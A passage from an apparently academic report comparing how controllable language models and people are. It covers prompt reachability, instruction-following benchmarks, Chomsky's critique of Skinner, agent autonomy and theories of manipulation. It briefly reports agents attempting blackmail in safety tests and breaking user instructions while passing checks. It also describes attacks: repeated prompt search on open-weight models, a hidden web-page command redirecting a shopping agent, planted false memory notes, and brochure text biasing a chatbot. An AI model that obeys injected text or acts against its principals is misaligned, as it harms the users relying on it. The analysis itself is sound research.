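In Bhargava's experiments, a token with a probability of 20% counts as reached if every other token has a lower probability. If the token were drawn at random, as is usual, the same prompt would fail four times out of five. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter standard, under which a model is controllable only if, for every meaningful target, some input makes the model almost certain to reach it.

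Their target is a meaning, which they define as a set of sentences that count as equivalent, such as "The shop is closed" and "The shop isn't open". This makes near-certainty more realistic to demand. If each token in a 50-token answer had a 99% chance of being the intended one, the model would produce that exact answer only about 61% of the time, but the probabilities of all the answers with the same meaning could add up to nearly 100%.

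Soatto and colleagues argue that a well-trained model can reach any meaning with at least a small probability, and that a chatbot is controllable in the stricter sense too. The second conclusion depends on assuming that every meaningful output has some meaningful input that leads to it. They postulated this without measuring it, so their work is better evidence of what controllability would require than of whether chatbots have it.

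*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer, small open-weight models by asking them for stories with a given level of formality, from 0 to 1. Another model scored each story. If the score didn't match the requested level, an automatic reply told the model whether the story was too formal or too informal and repeated the level. Each conversation started from one of many unrelated openings. A level counted as controllable if the model could come within 0.1 of it from at least 90% of the openings.

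When the first request contained no examples, none of the models could cover the whole range within five exchanges. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B could not. Corrections often made the models overshoot the requested level. A larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, tested without examples, missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for levels chosen at random. On easier tasks, such as producing an odd or even number, Gemma3-4B was almost perfect.

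These failures involved only one standard form of request, followed by one standard form of correction. Another prompt might have worked, because Cheng and colleagues had checked by hand that some input could produce stories at both ends of the scale.

Amo Alonso and Pavone suggest that regulators could use such measurements to certify what a model can and cannot be made to do. They describe the certificate as independent of any particular distribution of prompts. That seems too strong, because Cheng and colleagues say their guarantees hold only for the prompts, openings and scoring method that the tester chose. A random sample will probably miss a prompt that only one user in a million would type, and an attacker may be looking for exactly that prompt.

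### Whether people can find the prompt

A proof that a suitable prompt exists does not show that a person can find it, let alone that an ordinary instruction will do what its author meant.

Finding a prompt can be hard even for a computer. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved that deciding whether a suitable text prompt of reasonable length exists is *NP-complete*. A computer can quickly check a proposed prompt, but nobody knows a method that quickly solves every problem of this kind, and most computer scientists doubt one exists. The result concerns the worst case and the proof uses specially constructed models, so many useful prompts may be much easier to find, and Bhargava's search found thousands of short ones.

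Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, tested how well people do. They split a user's disappointment into two parts:

total shortfall = (best imaginable result − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − what the user gets)

To isolate the second part, they showed 277 people images produced by ten image models and gave them five attempts to get each image again from the model that had produced it. Other people rated 60% of the results unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

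Bad descriptions were only part of the problem. In 54% of cases, raters thought that a person's first prompt described the target better than it described the image it produced. People also learned little from their failures. When a language model reworded their first prompts without seeing the target or any results, its best attempts achieved 52% of the improvement that people's best attempts did.

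A smaller experiment with five language models gave similar results. People had to get a model to rewrite a news headline to match a target version, without using the target's own words. Raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results, and later attempts were not detectably better than first ones. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and the ban on using the target's words made the task artificially hard. With an image model, people's results improved more than twice as much when they chose from variations selected by a trained program as when they rewrote their prompts.

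### Whether ordinary instructions work

Most users write what they want and expect to get it. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in which a user makes a request over several messages and adds at most three requirements that a program can check, such as using certain keywords a given number of times. They kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 met every requirement in at least one of eight attempts. Even so, the best of the 14 models they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met all the requirements in 48.4% of the tasks, and the average was 25.1%.

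One success in eight attempts is a low standard, because a model that solves a task on 20% of single attempts will meet it 83% of the time. A strong model can therefore fail most attempts at a task that counts as solvable, so showing that a model can reach an output does not show that it will reach it almost certainly.

Most models succeeded about a third as often with three requirements as with one. The length of the conversation made no detectable difference, so forgetting does not seem to be the main problem. Reasoning raised the success rate of Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%.

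Long lists of rules are even harder to follow. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), none of five models wrote a single short essay that obeyed all 80 simple rules, such as including or avoiding a given word. Even a model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all 80 less than 2% of the time.

An agent can also finish a job in a way the user ruled out. *MultiVerse* (2026) tested agents on tasks with added instructions about how to behave. In 30.6% of the failed attempts, the agent passed every check on its results and final reply but broke one of these instructions. Agents had particular trouble with instructions about when to ask for clarification and which procedures to follow.

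### How controllable people and models are

#### Reliability

Some cues come close to controlling a model in Soatto's strict sense, such as Köbis and colleagues' instructions to cheat on die rolls and the default in the basket game. Both worked nearly every time on several models but less often on people. Other cues are much less dependable. Even with the social appeals in the Meincke study, models complied only about half the time.

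Compliance rates measure slightly different things in people and in models. A model's rate estimates how likely one system is to comply, while the rate for people is the share of individuals who complied. If half the people refuse, each may have had an even chance of refusing, or half may be people who would always refuse. Researchers cannot tell which is true if they ask each person only once.

#### Identical copies and repeated trials

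A researcher can return a model to exactly the same state by giving it the same text. As Soatto and colleagues note, the model then responds the same way whenever this is done, apart from random sampling. Bhargava's search depended on this. An attacker can likewise try any number of prompts on a downloaded copy of an open-weight model and then use only the one that worked. Commercial developers can make this harder by limiting access or by replacing the model with a new version that responds differently.

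Nobody can reset a person this way, because someone who has refused a request will remember the first version when they hear a second. So researchers can only compare groups of people, which shows the average effect of a message but not what any one person would have done without it.

#### Persistence

People remember a message for a while, whereas a prompt has no effect on a model once the text is gone from its input. Memory both helps and hinders control. An advertiser does not have to repeat the message in the shop, but cannot erase one that backfired and does not know what the customer has heard since. A developer has to send the system prompt again with every conversation, but knows exactly what it contains.

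#### Uniformity

All copies of a model have the same internal numbers, so a prompt works equally often on every copy that receives the same input. In practice the inputs differ, because businesses write their own system prompts and users add their own documents. McCauley and colleagues found wide differences between models when they tested conflicting instructions.

People differ before they receive any message, and this affects what repeating it can achieve. Suppose a fraudulent request succeeds 1% of the time. If one person in a hundred always falls for it and the rest never do, sending it to the same person 100 times gains nothing over sending it once. But if a model has a 1% chance of complying on each run, 100 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success. The attacker can target any copy of that model.

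### Why nobody has measured a person's reachable set

Cheng and colleagues' method shows how many trials such a measurement would need. Suppose researchers divide the formality scale into ten bands and want to find every band that at least 5% of the replies fall into. The chance of missing a given band in *m* conversations is at most 0.95^*m*, so the chance of missing any of the ten is at most 10 × 0.95^*m*. It takes 104 conversations, each started afresh from the same text, to bring this limit below 5%. To find out which bands the model can reach from most starting texts, the researchers would have to repeat this with dozens of texts.

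Researchers cannot return a person to an earlier state to repeat a test. They also cannot record a person's full starting state, which includes memories and private plans, or list all the permitted inputs, since a tone of voice or a smell may matter as much as words. Testing for the most important outputs would often be unethical. For example, to find out whether anything could make someone harm a stranger, an experimenter would have to keep trying to make them do it.

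Milgram's experiment shows how much researchers can learn without such a measurement. Like Bhargava's search, it could show that something was reachable but not that it was unreachable. Going to 450 volts was reachable that day for the men who did it, and the others might have gone on under different pressure. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that an output is out of reach for a model because they know every calculation the model performs, but they have no such description of a brain.

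Advertisers and governments rely on averages instead, such as the effect of extra advertising on a brand's total sales. If a government office sends a letter to 100,000 people and gets the average effect of the American nudge trials, 1.4 percentage points, about 1,400 more people will do what it asks. The office cannot predict who they will be, but it usually does not need to.

Such an office can also use feedback. It can send two versions of a letter to random groups, count the responses, and use the better version next time. This controls only the average response, much as one thermostat for a block of flats can keep the average temperature steady while some flats are too hot and others too cold. The office has to keep measuring, because a letter that worked well last year may work less well once people are used to it.

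## Whether people depend on stimuli as models depend on prompts

A letter from a government office reaches people who are already busy with plans of their own, whereas a language model does nothing until a program runs it on some text. In this sense, models act only when prompted, while people start things themselves. But people are never without input either, and neither fact settles how much of a response the input explains.

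### Starting without a prompt

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, notes that ChatGPT starts acting only when someone prompts it, whereas animals become active on their own. He treats this ability to start one's own behaviour as a minimal form of autonomy. But he also attributes the ability to computer-controlled characters in video games, and Chai and Railton describe a robotic vacuum cleaner that starts up periodically to check the floor for dust. The vacuum cleaner therefore meets Dung's standard and a chatbot doesn't, although the chatbot can do far more and would meet it if a developer added a timer.

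People also need something to prompt them to act. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) hold that any system that moves by itself has an external or internal driving force. In a machine, this is a goal set by its programmer, and in an animal, it is a goal supplied by evolution. Someone who wanders into the kitchen may be hungry or may have smelt coffee. Even in a dark, silent room, a person still has a body and memories to respond to, and one thought leads to another.

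Something similar happens in a model, because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next. A model run on only the marker that opens a text will still produce output.

"Acts only when prompted" can mean that nothing happens until someone runs the program, which is true of a chatbot but depends on the software around the model. It can also mean that the prompt determines what the model does. Psychologists and linguists had a similar dispute about people in the 1950s.

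### Skinner and Chomsky on speech

In *Verbal Behavior*, Skinner (1957) tried to explain speech by *stimulus control*, which means that an observer can predict behaviour from identifiable features of the surroundings. For example, someone hears a piece of music and says "Mozart", or looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner thought that subtle properties of the music or the painting controlled these responses.

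Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, replied that the person looking at the painting might just as well have said "Clashes with the wallpaper" or "Remember our camping trip last summer?" Skinner could then have named some other property of the painting as the stimulus. Similarly, if someone looks at a red chair and says "red", Skinner's theory holds that redness controls the response, and if they say "chair", that "chairness" does. "We identify the stimulus when we hear the response," Chomsky wrote, so the theory cannot predict what anyone will say.

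Chomsky added that people often talk about things that are not there. He had often used the words "Eisenhower" and "Moscow", though neither the man nor the city had ever acted on him as a stimulus. If a stimulus is something that makes a response more likely, people should say a friend's full name more often when the friend is facing them, but they do not.

He thought the problem was the word "stimulus". If it means only events proven to affect behaviour regularly, the theory fits rats pressing bars in a laboratory but very little speech. If it means anything a person might react to, the theory fits all speech, but nobody has shown that the effects are regular.

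Skinner's defenders can reply that his basic datum was the probability that a response "will occur at a given time", so the painting only has to make "Dutch" more likely. The introduction to the 2020 edition of Skinner's book adds that weak stimuli can combine. Few Americans would answer "George Washington" to any one of the hints "president", "Virginia", "false teeth" and "cherry tree", but most would after hearing several. This example meets Chomsky's objection because whoever gives the hints can predict the answer.

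Another example in the introduction does not meet this standard. A customer orders coffee under the combined influence of the smell, the clatter of cups, the menu, the waitress's question and another customer's order. But the menu and the waitress's question would have explained an order of tea equally well.

Many of the experiments in earlier sections identify the stimulus before the response. In the basket game, for instance, the researchers chose the default basket in advance, and making it the default made people much more likely to pick it. Chomsky allowed that such control is possible in "highly artificial cases". His objection still holds for ordinary conversation, where nobody can predict responses this way.

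Chomsky's objection that Skinner identified the stimulus only after seeing the response is also a useful test for explanations of language models. If a model accepts a harmful act after reading a list of animals that includes vipers, an observer who only then blames the vipers is open to the same objection. But Boix-Adsera and Tessler's formula also predicted fairly well how models would answer new prompts, so they had identified the stimuli before seeing the responses. Nobody has shown anything comparable for ordinary human talk, although their experiment allowed the models only two answers.

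### The argument that models are impelled but not inclined

*Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* (2026, author anonymous during peer review) builds an argument about AI on Chomsky's objection. It begins with René Descartes, who in 1637 proposed a way to tell a person from a machine built to look like one. He thought such a machine might utter words when something acted on its organs but could not arrange words to answer whatever anyone said to it. Language models can now do that, so the author stresses another part of the idea, that people's words suit a situation without the situation forcing them.

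The author distinguishes *productivity*, the ability to make new structures out of given elements according to rules, from *creativity*, which here has a special meaning. Speech is creative if it is new, suits the situation and has no fixed tie to a stimulus. The argument runs as follows:

1. Human speech is creative in this sense. People can talk about anything in any situation, or say nothing.
2. Attempts to find a cause for each remark fail, because they name the cause only afterwards. Pointing to complicated causes in the brain does not explain why people choose suitable words.
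3. A model produces an output whenever it receives an input, and otherwise produces nothing. Anyone can identify the input without knowing what it is about.
4. A model's answers suit the situation only because developers have shaped them to fit human judgments. The model either works properly or malfunctions.
5. Agents take more steps, but their actions still follow from a person's goals or from data in their surroundings.

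The author concludes that models are productive but not creative. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points, but the author considers even this only productive, because each run of the model was a response to an input. The title adapts a phrase of Chomsky's about how a machine may be impelled to act but cannot be inclined to, whereas people are often inclined to act without being impelled.

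### Whether unknown causes mean no causes

Researchers have not found the causes of ordinary remarks. But they cannot record or reset a person's full state, so they would probably have failed even if every remark had a cause. Their failure is therefore weak evidence that the causes do not exist.

The author replies that assuming such causes begs the question, and accepts that science may one day explain ordinary speech. This leaves only the claim that people and models *seem* to relate to their surroundings differently. In 1959 Chomsky wrote that predicting what a complex organism "(or machine)" will do requires knowing its internal structure as well as the stimuli. He did not claim then that speech has no causes. By 1994, in a passage that *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* quotes, he saw little reason to believe that normal behaviour is caused in any known sense.

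A chatbot would also seem free to someone who could not see most of its input. Suppose an observer sees the user's messages and the replies, but not the system prompt, the stored notes about the user or the random draws. The same message gets different but suitable replies on different days, and the observer cannot see what causes the difference.

The point about suitable words is stronger because it does not depend on ignorance. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens, so luck cannot explain why people usually say something sensible. But a language model also produces sensible sequences, by arithmetic that a computer carries out step by step. Causes can therefore produce new and suitable sentences.

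The author replies that a model's words are suitable only by standards that humans imposed on it. But people also learn from others what counts as a suitable remark, and they did not design their own brains. Dung argues that an account of agency should not depend on whether a being's abilities evolved or were designed. The author needs to explain why the origin matters here, and the fact that developers select for useful answers does not explain it.

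### How much the prompt explains

A model's output depends on its input, but also on its weights and usually on random sampling. The request "Tell me a story" explains why the model produces a story, but explains hardly anything about the plot. In the shock experiment, LFM2-24B nearly always continued to the last shock and Kimi-K2.5 never did. Both models worked from the same script, so the script alone cannot explain either model's behaviour.

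People's replies can also depend heavily on a question. Someone who asks a stranger for the time knows the stimulus in advance and can make a good guess at the response. The stranger could walk past without a word, whereas a chatbot produces an output even when it refuses. This difference depends partly on the software, since a developer can give an agent a command for doing nothing.

Researchers can measure how far a response depends on the prompt by changing the prompt while keeping everything else fixed, and then keeping the prompt fixed while changing everything else. The results would vary, since in the basket game the default determined almost every choice that some models made, while a request for a story leaves most of the story's content unspecified.

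### Agents that run for days

*Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as an example. The agent starts from a user's request, then gathers information, acts and checks the results. The author also finds that all 18 agent designs in a catalogue serve identifiable human goals. One design uses data from its surroundings to anticipate what the user wants, but the author counts those data as stimuli too.

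An initial request can explain very little about the later steps. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil describe Coscientist, a system instructed to perform a particular chemical reaction with the available materials. It searched the web for suitable conditions and later carried out the reaction in a real laboratory. The instruction explains why it was working on that reaction, but not why it chose its search terms.

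After an agent has worked for several days, most of its input may consist of its own notes and the results of its actions. If it started with 50 tokens of instructions and its input has grown to 500,000 tokens, the instructions make up 0.01% of the text. They may still guide every step or have lost most of their influence. To find out, researchers could give many copies of an agent the same request in different surroundings and measure how well the request predicts the subgoals the copies set.

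The author says that an agent's actions are "predictably linked" to its inputs, even after a delay. Showing this would require predicting the actions beforehand, rather than waiting for the agent to act and then tracing the action back to a request.

In safety tests, some agents have acted against their instructions, for example by attempting blackmail. The author classifies this as malfunction and attributes it to the test environment. By this rule, no behaviour could count against the theory, because the author can explain obedience as dependence on instructions and disobedience as dependence on surroundings. A person would also count as dependent under this rule if everything they saw, heard and remembered were on record.

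#### Random choices and open-ended agents

The author argues that random choices alone would not free an agent from its stimuli, because its actions would also have to be intentional and suit the situation. This seems right, since language models already make random draws, and we don't consider a die free because it lands at random. Dung similarly mentions a robot that picks all its movements at random. It might need no outside help, but it would not be pursuing anything.

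Another possibility is to let agents run without a specific task. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026, and within days the agents had written more than 120,000 posts. They discussed forming unions and started a religion called Crustafarianism. The author objects that people register the agents and tell them what to post about, and that a regular signal called a "heartbeat" encourages them to take part. The owners' directions are good evidence that the posts depend on prompts. The heartbeat is much weaker evidence, because it affects when an agent writes but provides little guidance on what to write. Similarly, people's body clocks wake them in the morning but don't determine what they say.

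### Autonomy as a matter of degree

In the July 2026 update of their paper, Chai and Railton list seven capacities that a system can have to a greater or lesser degree, rather than drawing a single line between agents and other things. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the shopping agent from the start of this report.

| Capacity | Meaning | In a shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Detecting the surroundings, its own state and the available actions | Reads a page and finds the buttons |
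| Goal-directedness | Having goals and using resources to reach them | Tries to buy the shoes its customer wants |
| Expectation | Estimating the value of each action | Judges which shop probably has them |
| Decision-making | Choosing an action and starting it | Opens that shop's page |
| Planning and self-monitoring | Carrying out a series of actions over time | Compares prices, then checks the basket |
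| Learning | Revising expectations when results differ from them | Stops using a shop that never has the right size |
| Autonomy | Using the other six more or less without outside control | Completes the purchase without asking for help |

A motion-sensitive light switch responds to a stimulus in a fixed way and has almost none of these capacities. A sponge larva has somewhat more, since it can swim towards light, avoid immediate threats and find a place to settle. Chai and Railton say that a language model by itself can act only in response to prompts. But an agent asked to buy a cinema ticket may look up film times and reviews, and consider the user's tastes, without further instructions.

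Autonomy in this sense means freedom from outside control, so an autonomous agent's actions can still have causes. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, got better as its developers removed human input, although every move resulted from a calculation. Researchers can also measure autonomy on the graded view by recording how long an agent works without help and which subgoals it sets, whereas nobody knows how to measure freedom from all stimuli.

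By this standard, the clearest remaining difference is that people can reject goals that others give them. Chai and Railton note that at the age of three or four, children in many cultures begin to resist adult requests they consider harmful or unfair. They think AI agents will also need some independent judgment, because an agent that obeyed everyone would obey people with bad intentions.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think a graded scale is not enough and propose a threshold, because people rely on a machine but may trust an agent and give it responsibilities. To count as an agent, something must act in ways that reflect its individual experience, and it must form new goals while pursuing those it was given. Some octopuses, for example, have learned that hunting with certain fish helps them catch prey, and may then start to look for those fish.

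Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged in 2024 that language models did not yet reach this threshold in the real world. They made a possible exception for characters in a simulated town, each controlled by a language model. The characters kept memories, made plans and changed them in response to events, although they sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or made one up. An agent that keeps notes for days and acts on them comes closer to the threshold than a chatbot that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones.

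### Whether the same agent persists

An agent can build up a history only if it remains the same agent. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that language model agents do. They think an observer should be able to distinguish an agent from its surroundings and recognise it as the same one within and across sessions, and that its goals and actions should be reasonably consistent.

They give four reasons why these agents fall short. The underlying model stores nothing between calls, its outputs are partly random, small changes of wording can alter its behaviour, and it receives everything as tokens. Adding a memory does not solve the problem, because the memory is just more input text. Two agents can share a model but use different or partly overlapping memory stores, and one agent can switch between stores, so it may be unclear how many agents there are.

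Perrier and Bennett argue that a new description can alter an agent, whereas a person remains the same person however anyone describes them. This is their reply to the objection that people change too. They accept that an agent's identity may matter little for some tasks as long as the agent does its job, but say that it could matter a great deal in complex plans with high stakes. They recommend measuring how stable an agent is before, during and after its use.

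Their argument is weaker when applied to dispositions that a model gets from training. In every condition, for example, Kimi-K2.5 refused to continue to the last shock. The parts that the text supplies, such as the agent's role, task and memories, are unstable.

An agent therefore depends on its input in a way that a person does not. Suppose a shopper finds a note in their pocket falsely saying that they always buy a certain brand. They can check it against their memory and throw it away. If someone adds the same sentence to a shopping agent's stored notes, the agent may have no other record of its customer's tastes to check it against.

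## Influence, manipulation or control

A false sentence in a shopping agent's notes can change what the agent buys. Whether the person who planted it controlled, manipulated or only influenced the agent depends on what these words mean, and most theories of them are about people. When these theories are applied to models, different prompts fall into different categories. An ordinary request mostly tells a model what its task is. An appeal that gets a model to do something it would usually refuse is closer to influence. Irrelevant wording chosen for its effect is closer to manipulation, although the person it wrongs is whoever relies on the model's answer.

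### Power as a difference in probability

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but he has no power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who sends traffic left or right at a junction where most of it goes straight ahead does have power. A has power over B, on this definition, to the extent that A "can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". The amount of power is a difference between two probabilities:

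amount of power = probability of the act if A intervenes − probability of the act if A does not

Suppose one of Dahl's students has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays. A polite request leaves the chance at 1%, so the request has no power. A threat to fail the student raises it to 99%, so the threat has a power of 0.98. Power can also be negative. It is −1 if a father's request to stay at home and mow the lawn always makes his son go swimming, when the son would otherwise have stayed at home.

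The persuasion rate starts from the same difference as Dahl's measure of power, and neither shows how the change came about. A friend who mentions that a bridge is closed may change a driver's route as reliably as a policeman would. Dahl also uses "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably. His measure takes the wishes of the person being influenced as given, so it misses any power that someone exercised earlier by shaping those wishes.

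Even with the formula, amounts of power are hard to compare. Dahl could get ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He saw no valid way to say who had more power, because the acts and the numbers of people differed. It is similarly hard to compare an advertiser that changes a few purchases in every thousand with a user who gets one model to write in French.

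### From persuasion to coercion

*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) distinguishes persuasion, manipulation and coercion to determine when a patient's consent is really the patient's own. In this scheme, persuasion works by giving someone reasons. Coercion is a deliberate threat so severe and believable that its target cannot resist it. Manipulation lies between the two and includes changing people's options without coercing them, changing the information they have, and playing on their psychology.

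In one of their examples, which also appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if a patient does not take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best choice, but takes it to stay on good terms with her. The patient could have refused, though it would have been awkward. On this account, by contrast, an illness cannot coerce or manipulate a patient, however desperate it makes them, because nobody intends its effect on their decision.

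Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that not all influence between argument and threat is manipulation. Someone who dresses up for a job interview neither argues nor threatens, but few people would call that manipulation.

### What makes an influence manipulative

Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses reason. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, for example, define it as influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Their definition may fit a surgeon who tells patients that an operation has a 90% survival rate, rather than a 10% death rate, so that more of them will accept it. It does not fit nagging or guilt trips, which are hard to miss.

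Others see manipulation as trickery that leads people into false beliefs, unsuitable emotions or misplaced attention. This fits what Iago does to Othello, but not a teenager who nags for a new phone, because nagging doesn't trick anyone. If manipulation is instead pressure short of coercion, the definition covers the teenager and the disapproving doctor, but not Iago. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers therefore count either trickery or pressure as manipulation, while others doubt that any definition can cover every case.

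The choice of theory has practical consequences. Klenk imagines a health app that looks at a user's purchases and tells them, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". The user would almost certainly notice this influence. A designer who wanted only to avoid hidden influence might allow the message, while one who worried about pressure would remove it.

Moti Gorin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that manipulation need not bypass or subvert reason. He describes it as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", which can happen even when the target reasons well. Suppose a politician gives voters sound arguments for a flood barrier, but only because a poll showed that the arguments would win votes. If the poll had gone the other way, the politician would have argued just as hard against the barrier. The voters respond to good reasons, but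 the politician did not choose those reasons because they were good. Klenk similarly thinks that the mark of manipulation is indifference to whether a method shows people any reason for what they are led to do.

These accounts of manipulation may be too broad. A barrister argues for whichever side has hired her, and few people think she manipulates the jury when her argument is sound. Perhaps she differs from a manipulator in that the jury knows why she is making the argument.

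### Acting from one's own reasons

Someone influenced by another person may still act freely enough to be responsible. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza propose that people are responsible for an act only if it comes from their own *reasons-responsive* mechanism. A mechanism here is a way of arriving at an act, such as ordinary deliberation, and it is reasons-responsive if it would lead to a different act when there was good reason for one.

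Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, calls this *guidance control* and distinguishes it from *regulative control*, the power to do otherwise. Suppose a device in a voter's brain would force a vote for one party if the voter began to lean towards the other. The voter chooses the first party anyway, so the device never acts. Fischer still considers the voter responsible, even though the voter could not have voted differently, because the device played no part in the decision.

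People must recognise reasons in a fairly regular way to meet this standard, but they need not always act on them, as long as some strong reason would have moved them. Many of the men who went to 450 volts in Milgram's laboratory plainly saw a reason to stop, and they would presumably have stopped if the learner had been their own child. They were therefore probably responsible for continuing. If an addict takes a drug because he knows it is futile to resist the urge, however, Fischer and Ravizza regard him as passive and not responsible, provided he was not to blame for becoming addicted.

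The mechanism also has to be the person's own. Fischer thinks that people make it their own by "taking responsibility" as they grow up. They come to believe that their choices affect the world and that other people may fairly react to them with feelings such as gratitude or resentment.

### Five tests and four cases

These accounts suggest five tests for any cue: whether the act would have happened anyway, whether the target could refuse, whether the cue worked through reasons, whether the target had aims of its own for the cue to work on or against, and who shaped the dispositions the cue relied on. The table applies them to a television advertisement for a familiar brand, the Rwandan station RTLM, the orders in Milgram's first published experiment, and a user's request for a summary in French.

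| Test | Advertisement | Wartime radio | Experimenter's order | Instruction to a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the act have happened anyway? | Nearly always | Usually | Rarely | No |
| Could the target refuse? | Easily | The radio, yes; an armed militia, less easily | Yes, with difficulty | Only as far as training allows |
| Did the cue work through reasons? | A little, but also through reminders and familiarity | Mostly through fear and hatred | Partly, through the value of science, and partly through pressure | Yes, in that the answer follows the meaning of the request |
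| Did the target have aims of its own? | Yes, and the cue worked on them | Yes, and the cue worked on hostile ones | Yes, and the cue worked against the wish not to hurt anyone | Few, apart from trained preferences and limits |
| Who shaped the dispositions? | Family, experience and earlier advertising | Family, politics and earlier propaganda | Family, school and the prestige of science | The developer, largely on purpose |

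On Dahl's measure, the instruction to the model is the most powerful of these cues. The orders in Milgram's laboratory had a power of 0.625, compared with letting the teachers choose the level themselves. A request for a French summary has a power close to 1, because the model nearly always writes one when asked and would otherwise have written nothing. A customer who asks a baker for a rye loaf has about as much power, because the baker hands it over and would not have done so unasked. But nobody would say that the customer controls the baker, who wants to sell bread. High power is better evidence of control when the target would have complied even with good reason not to.

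A cue with a small measured effect can still cause harm. The radio station RTLM accounted for only a small share of the violence in Rwanda, but that share involved tens of thousands of perpetrators.

Milgram's experimenter made no severe threat and some of the men refused, so he did not coerce them in Faden and Beauchamp's sense. Like the disapproving doctor, he relied on his role to make refusal awkward. Refusal is hard to interpret in a model. Fischer distinguishes the ability to do something else from the possibility that something else might happen by accident. If a model refuses the same request in two of 100 runs, the refusals may be due to chance. There would be better evidence of an ability to refuse if the model explained the safe dose of a medicine to a worried parent but declined when the user mentioned a plan to poison someone.

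The teachers' distress is evidence that the order went against something they wanted. A model asked for a summary has no other aim for the request to conflict with, but an agent already working on a task does. If a customer sends an agent to buy shoes and a web page contains a hidden command to buy a watch, both instructions reach the agent as text, but only the hidden one conflicts with an aim the agent is already pursuing. That aim came from the customer, who would also pay for the watch.

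### Requests and irrelevant cues

An ordinary request gives a model something like a reason for its response. A summary should be in French, for example, only because the user wants it in French. If the user asks for German instead, the right response changes, and so does the model's. The paraphrased story that reversed Qwen3-8B's moral judgment gave it no such reason. A request and a paraphrase can have equally large effects, so researchers can't distinguish them by the probability of compliance. They have to check whether an answer changes when the reasons change and stays the same when only irrelevant details change.

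A model may pass this check on some kinds of question and fail it on others. Qwen3-8B might respond sensibly to requests for different languages, but its answers to a moral question might depend on how someone described a clearing. Fischer and Ravizza likewise assess the mechanism behind a particular act rather than the person as a whole.

Whether an irrelevant cue is manipulation depends partly on how it got into the prompt. If a user happens to write "compact grassy glade", nobody intends the phrase to affect the answer. But someone who tests thousands of paraphrases and keeps the six that produce a "yes" is choosing words with as little regard for reasons as the manipulators Gorin and Klenk describe.

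A defender of this practice could say that every prompt must have some wording, so there can be no harm in choosing one. People defend nudges in the same way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers inevitably bump into one another. This does not entitle a passenger to shove a rival for a job out just before the door closes.

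The victim of a manipulative prompt can be the person using the model. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot for investment advice, and a fund has filled its brochure with irrelevant phrases that make the chatbot favour it. The customer buys into the fund for reasons unrelated to its merits, and could not easily discover why the chatbot recommended it. The fund has manipulated the customer through the chatbot, whether or not the chatbot has a will of its own.

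### Whether prompting is control, influence or neither

#### Control

Prompting could be called a form of control because developers train models to follow instructions, and anyone who writes a prompt can take advantage of this. When a developer writes the system prompt for its own model, the same company has shaped both the model's tendency to follow instructions and the instructions themselves. This comes close to Skinner's idea of arranging all the conditions of a response. No employer has comparable power over an employee, whose character formed before they took the job and who can leave it.

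The best objection is that the developer has most of this control, not whoever writes the prompt. A user has to work within the model's training and compete with the system prompt and any web pages an agent reads. The training that makes a model follow some instructions also makes it refuse others. Even when their requests are harmless, users often don't get everything they ask for, as the ComplexIF tests showed. The objection is weaker for open-weight models, because a user who downloads one can retrain it to stop refusing.

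#### Influence

Others would say that prompts only influence models, because models can refuse requests and weigh one instruction against another. In the Meincke study, models still refused many objectionable requests that came with social appeals. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, GPT 5.4 nearly always followed the system prompt, so it evidently gave weight to where an instruction came from, as an employee might.

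A sceptic can reply that a model doesn't weigh anything, because each piece of text only shifts the log-odds of an answer, and the model refuses when the total is low enough. But an ideal reasoner also adds log-odds when combining independent pieces of evidence, so this objection is not decisive. The more serious objection is that in open-weight models the size of each shift often depends on an instruction's position, as Laddha and colleagues found, and position is a poor reason to prefer one instruction to another. The word "weighing" fits a model only as far as the sizes of the shifts follow relevant differences, and models vary a great deal in this.

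#### Neither

On the remaining view, a prompt specifies a task for a model that has no will to bend. Someone who types a sum into a calculator does not control or influence it in the way one person can control or influence another. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, in a book that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that calling an influence manipulative compares it to operating a person as a mechanism. The comparison is a criticism because a person is more than a mechanism. A language model may not be, in which case manipulating it would wrong it no more than a pilot wrongs a plane by manipulating its controls. This view of prompts suits everyday requests for summaries and translations better than the other two do.

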